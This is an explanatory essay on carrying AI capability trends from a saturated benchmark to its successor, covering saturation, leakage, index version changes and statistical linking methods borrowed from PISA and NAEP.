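# Carrying AI capability trends from one benchmark to its replacement

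## Why benchmarks are replaced and what it means to match a successor

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. Because the tasks stay fixed, anyone can plot the best score against time, and many claims about the speed of AI progress come from such charts. But benchmarks eventually stop being useful, and the organisations that run them replace them. Scores on the successor mean something different, so a trend that began on the original benchmark can continue only if someone can convert the successor's scores into scores on the original.

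In the simplest case, a score is the share of tasks that a model gets right. Its floor is what a model with no relevant ability would get, which is zero if the task is to write a working program but about 25% from guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. Its ceiling is nominally 100%, but mistakes in the answer key lower it because even a perfect model loses those marks. Near either end, models of different ability can get almost the same score. Two models that solve no tasks may differ greatly in how close they are to solving one, and two that solve every task may differ greatly in how much harder a task they could solve.

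### Saturation, faulty tasks and leakage

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, called GPQA clearly saturated, along with many other reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, gives scores for five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their scores range from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a version of the test, but from 21.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer benchmark of scientific work at a computer terminal.

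Some benchmarks are replaced because their tasks are faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that reject working solutions. A plateau on such a benchmark may be due more to the tests than to the models. The grading can also be at fault. Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that benchmarks AI models, found that its 60-second limit on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, was failing programs that were correct but slow, and raised the limit to 300 seconds. Repairs like these can leave most of the benchmark unchanged. Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept the 89 tasks of its predecessor and fixed their instructions and environments, and Epoch AI has also issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard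 mathematics problems.

The third reason for replacing a benchmark is leakage. Once tasks or their solutions are public, they can end up in the training data of new models, and a score may then rise because the answers were in that data. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the training data of both models might have included the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop could come from leakage, from the newer vulnerabilities being harder to exploit, or from both, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

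Benchmarks are often replaced for several reasons at once. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten benchmarks. It dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, corrected errors in the answer key of a long-document test, and doubled to 40% the weight of tests whose questions or answers it keeps private to make them harder to game.

### How common saturation is

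Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Any benchmark taken from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. They then added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark.

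Their definition has two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models bunch together well below that level, Akhtar and colleagues speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. To put a number on the bunching they take the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap by an estimate of its statistical noise:

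$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $S$ is the saturation index. $S$ is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Values of 0.7 and above count as high, and values of 0.9 and above count as very high.

The usual formula for sampling error has $n$ where this index has $\sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison. This choice can change how saturated a benchmark appears. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%. Its index is 0.96 (very high saturation) with $\sqrt{n}$, but 0.44 (moderate) with $n$. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ across their whole set, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank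 correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories.

Under the paper's preferred setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The ranking behind that count is more robust than the count. Some of the 29 may also be stagnant rather than saturated, because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling and so cannot distinguish scores clustered at 40% from scores clustered at 95%.

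Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, though the age trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ in the formula reduces the noise and therefore the index. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

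They also found no difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful. The set included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence. The conclusion is still plausible, because keeping tasks secret protects against leakage but does not stop models from getting better at them. If more than two in five benchmarks saturate within about two years, any long trend will probably have to span at least one replacement.

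### One model, two scores

Joining raw scores across such a change can be misleading, as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows. Its version history lists nine numbered versions between January and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, when version 4.1.1 was current, and OpenAI reported a score of 61.2 on that version. Later that month, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 53 on version 4.3.

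Artificial Analysis published the 53 itself. The 61.2 comes from OpenAI's launch table, but it is consistent with Artificial Analysis's statements. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August, it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, and OpenAI's table lists 63.1. Artificial Analysis's launch-day comment on Astra, which OODA Loop reproduced, described performance similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 60.9 in the same table.

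| Model | Version 4.1.1, from OpenAI | Version 4.3, from Artificial Analysis | Change (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Suppose a chart of OpenAI's best models plotted each model's score on the benchmark version in use when the model was added, and Astra was added after the version changed. The line would fall from 60.9 to 53, as if the company had released a much weaker model. But Astra scores higher than Sol on both versions, by 0.3 points on 4.1.1 and by six points on 4.3.

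Adding a constant to every new score does not fix the chart. The three Claude models lost 12 or 13 points each, so adding that much back would roughly correct their scores, but it would raise Astra to 65 or 66, well above the 61.2 it scored on the earlier version. Astra was below Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the earlier version and is above both on the later one, so no rule that gives higher old scores to higher new ones can reproduce all five pairs exactly. Random error is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because Astra went from about two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead, and VentureBeat reported in January that Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.0.

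Tests that were not in version 4.1.1 of the index carry 40% of the weight in version 4.3. One of them is Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis reports Astra 19.2 points ahead of Sol. Because the test has a weight of 10%, it accounts for about 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead on the index. Artificial Analysis' model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the same model at 57 on the 5.0 series that followed.

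Artificial Analysis deals with this by moving its published scores to the new version, as it did for 4.1.1, a patch that changed most models' scores by less than a point. This keeps the current table consistent, but it does not help with older models that nobody runs again or with old scores that remain in other people's charts.

### What a matched successor adds

Version 4.3 is harder than version 4.1.1, which it succeeds, and Artificial Analysis does not present scores on the two as equivalent. The same is true of the change to version 4.0 in January, which lowered top scores from 73 to 50 or below and was meant to restore room for improvement, according to VentureBeat. A successor of this kind serves its purpose if it separates the current models. Some of the replacements that Epoch AI recommends differ even more from their predecessors because they introduce images, much longer tasks,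 outputs that are hard to grade, or mathematics problems that no human has solved. A score on one of these may have no sensible equivalent on GPQA.

A successor is matched when someone has worked out a function that converts its scores to equivalent scores on the original, and has shown that the converted scores agree with the original scores for models measured on both. Educational testers, who face the same problem when an exam changes from one year to the next, call this linking or, under strict conditions, equating. A matched successor can be far harder than the original, and needs to be if the original has saturated.

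Matching a benchmark to its successor requires something the two have in common. Without it, a lower score on the successor could mean weaker models or harder tasks, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. The common element can be a set of tasks that appear in both benchmarks, provided they have not leaked in the meantime and work the same way in the successor. It can be a set of paired models, meaning models scored on both benchmarks, like the five in the table above. It can also be an outside measure that applies to the tasks in both, such as the time a skilled person needs to complete each task, which the research organisation METR uses for its task suites.

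With paired models, the raw material looks like this (the scores are invented):

| Model | Score on the original | Score on the successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 10% |
| D | 70% | 25% |
| E | 85% | 45% |
| F | 97% | 70% |
| G | 97% | 85% |

Suppose a new model, tested only on the successor, scores 35%. That lies between D and E, so its equivalent score on the original should lie between 70% and 85%. Any conversion would have to narrow this range, and adding a fixed number of points would not work because the gap between the two scores is 45 points for D and 40 for E.

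Models C, D and E define the overlap range, the range of capability in which paired models exist and their scores still differ on both benchmarks. Below this range, the successor is at its floor. A and B are 20 points apart on the original but both score 0% on the successor, so a successor score of 0% could correspond to 10%, 30% or anything near them on the original. Above the range, the original is near its ceiling. F and G differ by 15 points on the successor, but both score 97% on the original. A later model that scores 95% on the successor has no paired model above it for comparison, and the original has only three points left to reflect any improvement measured on the successor.

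## Deciding which trend claims must survive the change

How good a conversion between benchmarks has to be depends on the trend claim it has to support. A very crude conversion is enough to show that this year's best model beats last year's, but a claim that progress has sped up by 20% needs a much better one. Some errors that would invalidate the 20% claim don't affect other claims, so it helps to choose the claims before fitting anything.

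Call a model's score on the original $x$ and its score on the successor $y$. The simplest useful conversion is a straight line:

$$x = a + b\,y$$

Here $b$ is the number of original points that one successor point is worth, and $a$ shifts every converted score by the same amount. Analysts estimate both from paired models, using methods that differ in how they treat the noise in the two scores.

### What each claim requires

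| Claim | What the conversion must get right |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another, and both have successor scores | Only that higher successor scores convert to higher original scores |
| A model with only a successor score is better than a model with only an original score | The converted score of the first model, to within the gap between the two |
| One gap between successor scores is twice as large as another | That the relation is a straight line; $a$ and $b$ can both be wrong |
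| The size of a gap, in original points | $b$ |
| The trend slope after the change, in original points a year | $b$ |
| A single trend slope fitted across the change | $a$ and $b$ |
| The acceleration ratio between two periods, both after the change | That the relation is a straight line |
| The acceleration ratio between a period before the change and one after it | $b$ |
| The doubling time after the change | That converted values are proportional to true ones |
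| The date on which the best score crosses a threshold | The successor score equivalent to that threshold |

An increasing conversion cannot reverse the order of two successor scores, whatever its shape. Ratios of gaps are more fragile. For three models with successor scores $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, a straight line gives

$$\frac{x_3 - x_2}{x_2 - x_1} = \frac{b\,(y_3 - y_2)}{b\,(y_2 - y_1)} = \frac{y_3 - y_2}{y_2 - y_1}$$

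The subtraction removes $a$ and the division removes $b$. If the true relation is a curve, the two sides are no longer equal, and they can differ enough that progress speeds up on one benchmark and slows down on the other. Models C, D and E in the invented example above scored 50%, 70% and 85% on the original and 10%, 25% and 45% on the successor. Suppose their developers released them in that order, a year apart. On the successor, the best score rose by 15 points and then by 20, so progress sped up by a factor of 1.33. On the original, it rose by 20 points and then by 15, so progress slowed to 0.75 of its earlier pace, even though the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

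Neither reading is a mistake, because an acceleration ratio only has meaning relative to a stated scale. A step from 50% to 70% correct is not necessarily as large an improvement as a step from 70% to 90%. Converting successor scores to the original's scale lets someone continue a claim that others made on that scale, but it doesn't show that the original scale was better for measuring acceleration. Even Epoch AI's test for acceleration, which uses a scale fitted to many benchmarks, produces a ratio that depends on that scale.

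A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the best time horizon grows from 60 to 480 minutes in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. A conversion that makes every horizon 50% too long gives 90 and 720 minutes, which is still three doublings. A conversion that adds an hour to every horizon gives 120 and 540 minutes, and the doubling time becomes about five and a half months.

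The 50% error matters if the doubling time spans the change. If the 60 minutes comes from the original suite of tasks and is correct, but the later figure comes from the successor and is 720 minutes instead of 480, the apparent doubling time is about 3.3 months.

Unlike most trend claims, the date of a threshold depends on the conversion at a single score. Suppose the threshold is 80% on the original benchmark, and we know only that the conversion is increasing. The threshold lies between the original scores of models D and E, which scored 25% and 45% on the successor, so the equivalent successor score is somewhere between those two. If the best successor score rises by 5 points a year, it takes four years to cross that range, and the threshold date could fall anywhere in those four years. A straight line between D and E would put the equivalent score at about 38%. That estimate could be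 wrong if the conversion isn't linear between D and E, but an error elsewhere in the conversion would not change the date.

The error in a threshold date, the date when a trend reaches a given score, is roughly the error in the converted score divided by the trend's slope. A 3-point error moves the date by about four months if the best score rises 10 points a year, but by a year and a half if it rises 2 points a year. Threshold dates are therefore least reliable where progress on the chosen scale is slow, which often includes the last few points below a benchmark's ceiling.

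### An error in b

Suppose the best score on the original rose by 10 points a year until the change, and the best score on the successor then rises by 5 points a year. If the true value of $b$ is 2, the pace has not changed, because 5 successor points are worth 10 original points. But an analyst who fits $b = 2.4$ will compute a later slope of $2.4 \times 5 = 12$ points a year and an acceleration ratio of $12/10 = 1.2$. In general, an error in $b$ multiplies the true ratio by the fitted $b$ divided by the true $b$.

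A chart may give no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the true conversion is $x = 10 + 2y$ and the fitted line is $x = 2 + 2.4y$. The two happen to agree at $y = 20$, the best successor score at the time of the change.

| Years after the change | Best successor score | True original equivalent | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 60 | 62 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 74 |
| 3 | 35 | 80 | 86 |

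The converted scores join the earlier ones without a jump, but the trend bends upward at the date of the change, as it would if progress had sped up then. The error is zero at the join and grows by 2 points a year, so the trend appears to reach a threshold of 80 after two and a half years instead of three.

Testing more models on the successor would make the estimate of 5 points a year more precise, but the analyst would still multiply it by the same wrong $b$. The uncertainty in $b$ carries over in full to the acceleration ratio. If $b$ has a standard error of 10%, a ratio of 1.2 is at most about two standard errors from no acceleration, even if both slopes are known exactly. A ratio of 2 would be much safer, because the fitted $b$ would have to be twice the true one to produce it without any real acceleration.

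An apparent acceleration is also suspect if it starts when the benchmark changed, because an error in $b$ would produce the same chart as a real change of pace. If it starts a year later, so that the periods before and after it are both measured on the successor, an error in $b$ cannot explain it, although a curved relation could.

### An error in a

An error in $a$ raises or lowers all the converted scores together, which produces a step at the join. Consider three yearly scores before the change and three after it, and suppose that the fitted $a$ is 3 points too high. Measured from the midpoint of the series, the six dates are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years. A least-squares slope is the sum of each date times its score, divided by the sum of the squared dates. The step adds 3 points to each of the last three scores, so the amount it adds to the slope is

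$$\frac{3\,(0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5)}{2\,(0.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2.5^2)} = \frac{13.5}{17.5} \approx 0.77 \text{ points a year}$$

This overstates a true slope of 10 points a year by about 8% and one of 2 points a year by 39%.

The step adds less to the trend when the data cover more years. With six yearly scores on each side, it adds 0.38 points a year. Adding more models from the same years makes little difference, because the step would still add 0.75 points a year to the trend in a dense series of scores covering three years on each side.

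Fitting a separate slope to each side of the change avoids the problem, because all the scores on a side have the same error. The acceleration ratio between the two slopes is then correct as long as $b$ is. But the periods have to be divided exactly at the change. If the later period also includes the last score from the original benchmark, its slope rises by 0.9 points a year, and a steady pace of 10 points a year appears as an acceleration ratio of 1.09.

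An analyst who wants a single slope across the change but doesn't trust $a$ can fit one slope with a separate starting level for each benchmark. The regression then estimates the step from the data and removes it. With three yearly scores on each side, this roughly doubles the standard error of the slope, because the difference in level between the two halves of the series no longer counts as evidence of progress. This method does not correct an error in $b$.

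### PISA's link error

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. Successive rounds share some questions to keep scores on the same scale, but much else can change. In 2015, PISA made computers the main way of taking the test and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong.

The OECD left its published results from earlier rounds as they were and added the uncertainty from such changes to its trend estimates. The formula in the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) for the standard error of a change since an earlier round $t$ is

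$$\sigma(\Delta) = \sqrt{\sigma_{2018}^2 + \sigma_t^2 + e^2}$$

The first two terms are the squared standard errors of the two scores, such as a country's mean reading scores in 2018 and 2015. The third is the square of the link error, $e$, which represents the uncertainty in placing the old scores on the new scale. Between 2015 and 2018 the link error was 3.93 points in reading, 2.33 in mathematics and 1.51 in science.

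To see how much this matters, suppose that a country's mean reading score has a standard error of 2.5 points in each round. Without the link error, the standard error of the change would be 3.5 points, and a change of 6.9 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With the link error, these figures become:

| Students tested in each round | Standard error of each mean | Standard error of the change | Smallest significant change |
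|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Sample large enough to halve the standard error | 1.25 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Unlimited sample | 0 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

Even if the country tested an unlimited number of students, it could not distinguish a change of 7 points from an artefact of the link. Monseur and Berezner described how two other international school surveys, TIMSS and PIRLS, left this uncertainty out of the standard errors of their trends and included only sampling and measurement error.

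The reason that more students do not help lies in how the OECD estimates the link error. It takes the answers that students gave in an earlier round and scores them under two calibrations, meaning two sets of estimates of how the questions behave. One is the calibration that produced the published results, and the other is the new one. Each country then has two mean scores from the same answers. In the notation of the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report*, slightly simplified, the squared link error for $G$ countries is

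$$e^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(m_{g,1} - m_{g,2}\right)^2$$

where $m_{g,1}$ and $m_{g,2}$ are the two means of country $g$. If the means of five countries moved by −4, −1, 0, 2 and 3 points, the link error would be about 2.4 points. In practice the OECD replaces this calculation with one based on medians, so that a few unusual countries cannot dominate it.

Both means come from the same students, so sampling error cancels out of the difference, leaving only the effect of the change in calibration. Even if a country tested every 15-year-old, its mean would still move when the OECD changed the calibration. Rounds can be linked more accurately when they have more in common. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* notes that TIMSS and PIRLS share 60% of their questions with the next round for this purpose, and that comparisons within one round have no linking error.

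Running each model more times on the successor benchmark, or testing more new models on it, makes successor scores more precise but leaves the conversion between the two benchmarks as uncertain as before, just as testing more students would with an educational test. Having more models tested on both benchmarks, or more tasks shared between them, would improve the conversion.

PISA's link error has two limits. First, the calculation matches the two calibrations to each other before comparing countries, so the differences add up to zero. If taking the test on a computer had lowered every country's score by 5 points, the formula would not detect it. A common shift like this produces a step in an AI trend where the old and new benchmarks join. Second, *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) concluded that the link error is not a more general version of the method the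 OECD used before 2015, and that the two capture different sources of uncertainty. The older method was based on how much a trend varies with the choice of questions.

The other limit is that the OECD treats the link error as the same at a score of 400 as at 600. It allows for an error in $a$ but assumes that $b$ is right. This is why the OECD leaves the link error out of comparisons such as the gap between boys and girls, where an equal shift in everyone's score cancels out. If $b$ were uncertain too, the link error would have to grow with distance from the scores where the fitted line is most reliable. In the worked example, the fitted line was exact at a successor score of 20 and 6 points too high at 35.

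Large changes can remain clear despite a lot of this uncertainty. The OECD reported that average reading scores across its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025. The largest link error in its table for the 2018 round was 7.77 points, for reading since 2003. An error of that size would be less than a third of the fall. A change of 5 points over the same period would be hard to interpret.

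The OECD uses simulation to estimate the uncertainty in claims that are not simple differences. For the share of students above a cut-off, it draws 500 random errors from a distribution whose standard deviation equals the link error. It adds each error to all the students' scores, recomputes the share, and takes the standard deviation of the 500 results. This uncertainty differs between countries because it depends on how many students score close to the cut-off. For slopes fitted across several rounds, the OECD draws 2,000 sets of errors, which are correlated between rounds as they are in the links. It also calculates separate link errors for curved trends.

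The same approach works for an AI trend. An analyst can draw many pairs of $a$ and $b$ from their estimated uncertainty, convert the successor scores with each pair, and record the resulting slope, acceleration ratio or threshold date. The analyst has to draw $a$ and $b$ jointly, because a fitted line that is too steep usually starts too low. In the worked example, the fitted $b$ of 2.4 came with a fitted $a$ of 2, when the true $a$ was 10. Combining the fitted $b$ with the true $a$ would give a converted score of 58 at the join, whereas the fitted pair gives the correct 50.

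## Scoring the same models on both benchmarks and fitting the conversion

To estimate $a$ and $b$, an analyst needs either models scored on both benchmarks or tasks that the two benchmarks share. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* describes the same choice in educational testing, where either the same people take both tests, or different people take each test and everyone answers a common set of questions.

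### Paired models and shared tasks

Giving both tests to the same people requires relatively few people, because differences in ability cancel out of the comparison. But Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes that the results are sound only if tiredness, practice and the order of the tests don't affect them. This is mostly not a problem for AI models, because a model with fixed weights starts each task afresh unless the evaluator lets it keep notes between tasks.

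The small number of paired models limits this method. Holland cites a conversion between the ACT and the SAT, two US college admission tests, based on more than 100,000 students who had taken both. Two AI benchmarks might have eight or twenty paired models, and several of them may come from the same company and resemble each other.

Shared tasks help when nobody can run the older models on the successor. Suppose the older models took the original, the newer models took the successor, and all of them took a block of shared tasks. The analyst uses the newer models to convert a successor score $y$ into a score $s$ on the shared tasks, and then uses the older models to convert $s$ into an original score $x$:

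$$s = \mu_s^{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_s^{\text{new}}}{\sigma_y^{\text{new}}}\left(y - \mu_y^{\text{new}}\right), \qquad x = \mu_x^{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_x^{\text{old}}}{\sigma_s^{\text{old}}}\left(s - \mu_s^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Say the older models averaged 50% on the original (standard deviation 20 points) and 40% on the shared tasks (standard deviation 16). The newer models averaged 56% on the shared tasks (standard deviation 12) and 30% on the successor (standard deviation 15). A successor score of 40% is 10 points above the newer models' mean, which corresponds to 8 points above their mean on the shared tasks, or 64%. That 64% is 24 points above the older models' mean on the shared tasks, which corresponds to 30 points above their mean on the original, or 80%.

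In this design, none of the newer models has a score on the original benchmark. The analyst therefore has to assume that the shared tasks relate to the original in the same way for newer models as for older ones, and can't test this with the data. Moses adds that the shared tasks should be representative of both tests, which is difficult to arrange when the successor is much harder. The tasks that fit in both will tend to be the hardest of the original and the easiest of the successor.

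Leakage does more damage here than elsewhere. If the shared tasks have leaked and the newer models gain 4 points on them as a result, those models look stronger than they are, the successor looks harder than it is, and every converted score in the example rises by 5 points. So running the same models on both benchmarks is safer if evaluators can still do it, and any shared tasks can serve as a check.

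### What has to stay the same

The conditions Moses lists for educational tests include the instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures, permitted aids, and whether students work on paper or on a computer. For AI models, the nearest equivalents are the prompt, the time or compute budget, the grading, the tools (such as a code interpreter or web search), and the software that passes tasks and results to and from the model.

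Keeping these conditions constant over time on each benchmark matters more than matching them across the two. A successor made of day-long tasks needs a larger budget than an exam does, and the conversion can account for the difference. The paired models should run on the original benchmark under the conditions that produced the published trend, and on the successor under the conditions that will apply to later models.

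Suppose the published scores came from models without tools, and an analyst reruns the original benchmark with a code interpreter that adds 5 points. Every converted score will then be 5 points too high for the trend it extends, and the chart will show a jump where the two series meet. If the interpreter helps strong models more than weak ones, $b$ will be wrong too. A time limit can also affect scores, as Artificial Analysis's old 60-second limit on SciCode did for any model that tended to write slow programs.

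### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known demonstration that small changes of this kind can produce a false trend comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students across the United States. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial fall in reading performance among 9- and 17-year-olds compared with earlier assessments, alongside a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. It's hard to think of any change in schools or homes that would cause this in two years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that it was apparently the first abnormal result in the programme's 18-year history. Officials delayed the results, then published them without the comparison with earlier years.

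NAEP had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of age eligibility, one round of testing each spring instead of three over the school year, and the inclusion of four subject areas. The order and context of the reading questions had also changed, so a student could see an old question after a different set of questions, or with less time left to answer it.

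An expert panel concluded that the changes in design and administration had caused the drop, and suggested that these changes might have hurt poorer students in particular. But the panel was not unanimous. As Rothman reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988), Jeanne Chall, a Harvard education professor, argued that the declines were real.

Scores from 1984 and 1986 could not show whether the decline came from the students or the test, because both had changed. So in 1988 NAEP ran a bridge study, giving the 1984 version of the test to some students and the 1986 version to others. If the two groups are comparable, any gap between their scores must come from the tests. Analysts can then adjust the 1986 results for that gap and see how much of the decline remains.

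Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Education Week's (1990) account of it, reading performance declined slightly in 1986 and recovered by 1988. Zwick (1992) also attributed only part of the apparent drop to the changes in the test. Chall was therefore right that performance had declined, but most of the apparent drop that had alarmed people was an artefact. The *Context Effects* page of NAEP's technical documentation concludes that changes in question context and time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when the aim is to measure small changes.

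An AI evaluator can run a bridge study more cheaply than NAEP could, by scoring the same models on the same benchmark under the old and new conditions. METR needed such a comparison when it changed its test software between task suites.

*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a tension between keeping an assessment up to date and keeping its results comparable, and a bridge study doesn't remove it. NAEP ended up with two assessments, one kept stable to measure long-term trends and another that could follow changes in what schools teach. Their trend lines don't quite match over the years they both cover. The equivalent for AI would be to keep running the original benchmark on new models for as long as it still distinguishes between them, which would also supply more models scored on both benchmarks.

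### Three ways to fit the conversion

Suppose eight paired models have these invented scores:

| Model | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% |
| 6 | 72% | 35% |
| 7 | 81% | 45% |
| 8 | 91% | 60% |

**Linear matching** chooses the straight line that gives the converted successor scores the same mean and standard deviation as the original scores:

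$$x = \mu_x + \frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}\,(y - \mu_y)$$

The original scores have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 21. The successor scores have a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 17.5. So $b = 21/17.5 = 1.2$ and $a = 62 - 1.2 \times 27.5 = 29$. A new model's score of 40% on the successor converts to $29 + 1.2 \times 40 = 77\%$ on the original.

The method is more than a century old. Holland recounts that in 1914 the psychologist Truman Kelley criticised a proposal to make two sets of scores comparable by multiplying them until their means agreed, and argued for matching the standard deviations as well. Here, multiplying would use a factor of $62/27.5$, or about 2.25, and would convert Model 8's 60% to an impossible 135%. Linear matching also produces an impossible score, converting the same 60% to 101%.

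**Equipercentile matching** treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of the paired models falls at or below each of them. If $F(x)$ is that share on the original and $G(y)$ is that share on the successor, the conversion is

$$x = F^{-1}\big(G(y)\big)$$

With eight models, this means sorting each column separately and matching the scores in order, from lowest to highest. It pairs 5% with 25%, 10% with 40%, 15% with 50%, 20% with 60%, 30% with 72%, 35% with 77%, 45% with 81% and 60% with 91%. A successor score of 40% is halfway between 35% and 45%, so it converts to 79%, halfway between 77% and 81%.

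The conversion can take any increasing shape and can't produce a score above 100%, but it follows the noise in individual scores. If Model 6 had scored 75% on the original instead of 72%, the equivalent of a successor score of 30% would have risen by the full 3 points, compared with 0.4 under linear matching. Testers with thousands of students smooth out such irregularities, but eight models provide too few scores for smoothing to help much. The method also can't convert successor scores above 60%, the highest in the table.

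**Linear matching after a logit transform** is a compromise. The logit of a score $p$, written as a fraction, is the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage leaves little room for differences. The analyst transforms both columns, applies linear matching to the logits and transforms the result back. In the example the logits have means of 0.60 and −1.19 and standard deviations of 1.027 and 1.024, which gives

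$$\text{logit}(x) \approx 1.80 + 1.00\,\text{logit}(y)$$

Because the slope is almost exactly 1, the conversion multiplies the odds by $e^{1.80}$, or about 6. A successor score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Six times that is 4 to 1, which is 80%.

| Successor score | Linear | Equipercentile | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 25% | 24% |
| 25% | 59% | 66% | 67% |
| 40% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| 60% | 101% | 91% | 90% |

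The three methods agree to within 3 points at a successor score of 40% but differ by about 10 points at either end, which is enough to change a claim about acceleration. Suppose the best successor score rises from 5% to 25% in one year and from 40% to 60% in a later year. Linear matching converts both gains to 24 points on the original scale, so the pace is the same. Equipercentile matching gives gains of 41 and 12 points, and the logit gives 43 and 10, so the later pace is about a quarter of the earlier one.

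Linear and equipercentile matching give similar answers when the two sets of scores have distributions of similar shape. That is unlikely for an original and a much harder successor, because scores bunch near the top of the original and near the bottom of the successor. The logit handles this curvature with only two fitted numbers, so I expect it to suit small sets of models better than equipercentile matching, as long as the real relation has roughly the shape the logit imposes. Comparing the logit with equipercentile matching is a reasonable test of that condition, and here the two stay within about a point of each other at all four scores.

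Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the count, but the result then depends on the number of tasks. A score of 0 out of 50 becomes about 1%, which converts to about 6% on the original benchmark, while 0 out of 500 becomes 0.1%, which converts to 0.6%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the analyst also has to rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% before taking logits.

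### Why ordinary regression is the wrong tool

The trend line in a spreadsheet is a least-squares regression, and it is tempting to use one to convert scores. Moses gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$x = \mu_x + r\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}\,(y - \mu_y)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This is linear matching with the slope multiplied by $r$. In the example $r$ is 0.90, so the slope falls from 1.2 to 1.08 and every converted gap shrinks by 10%.

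Regression shrinks predictions toward the average because doing so minimises the prediction error. A model with an unusually high successor score was probably a little lucky, so the best guess for its original score is closer to the average. This is the right approach for predicting one score for someone who resembles the people in the data, as in Holland's example of forecasting a student's SAT result from a preliminary test.

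Regression doesn't suit a trend because it treats part of the later models' improvement as luck. Those models score above the average of the paired models mainly because they are better. If progress continues at the same pace after the benchmark changes, an analyst who uses regression will find an acceleration ratio of 0.9.

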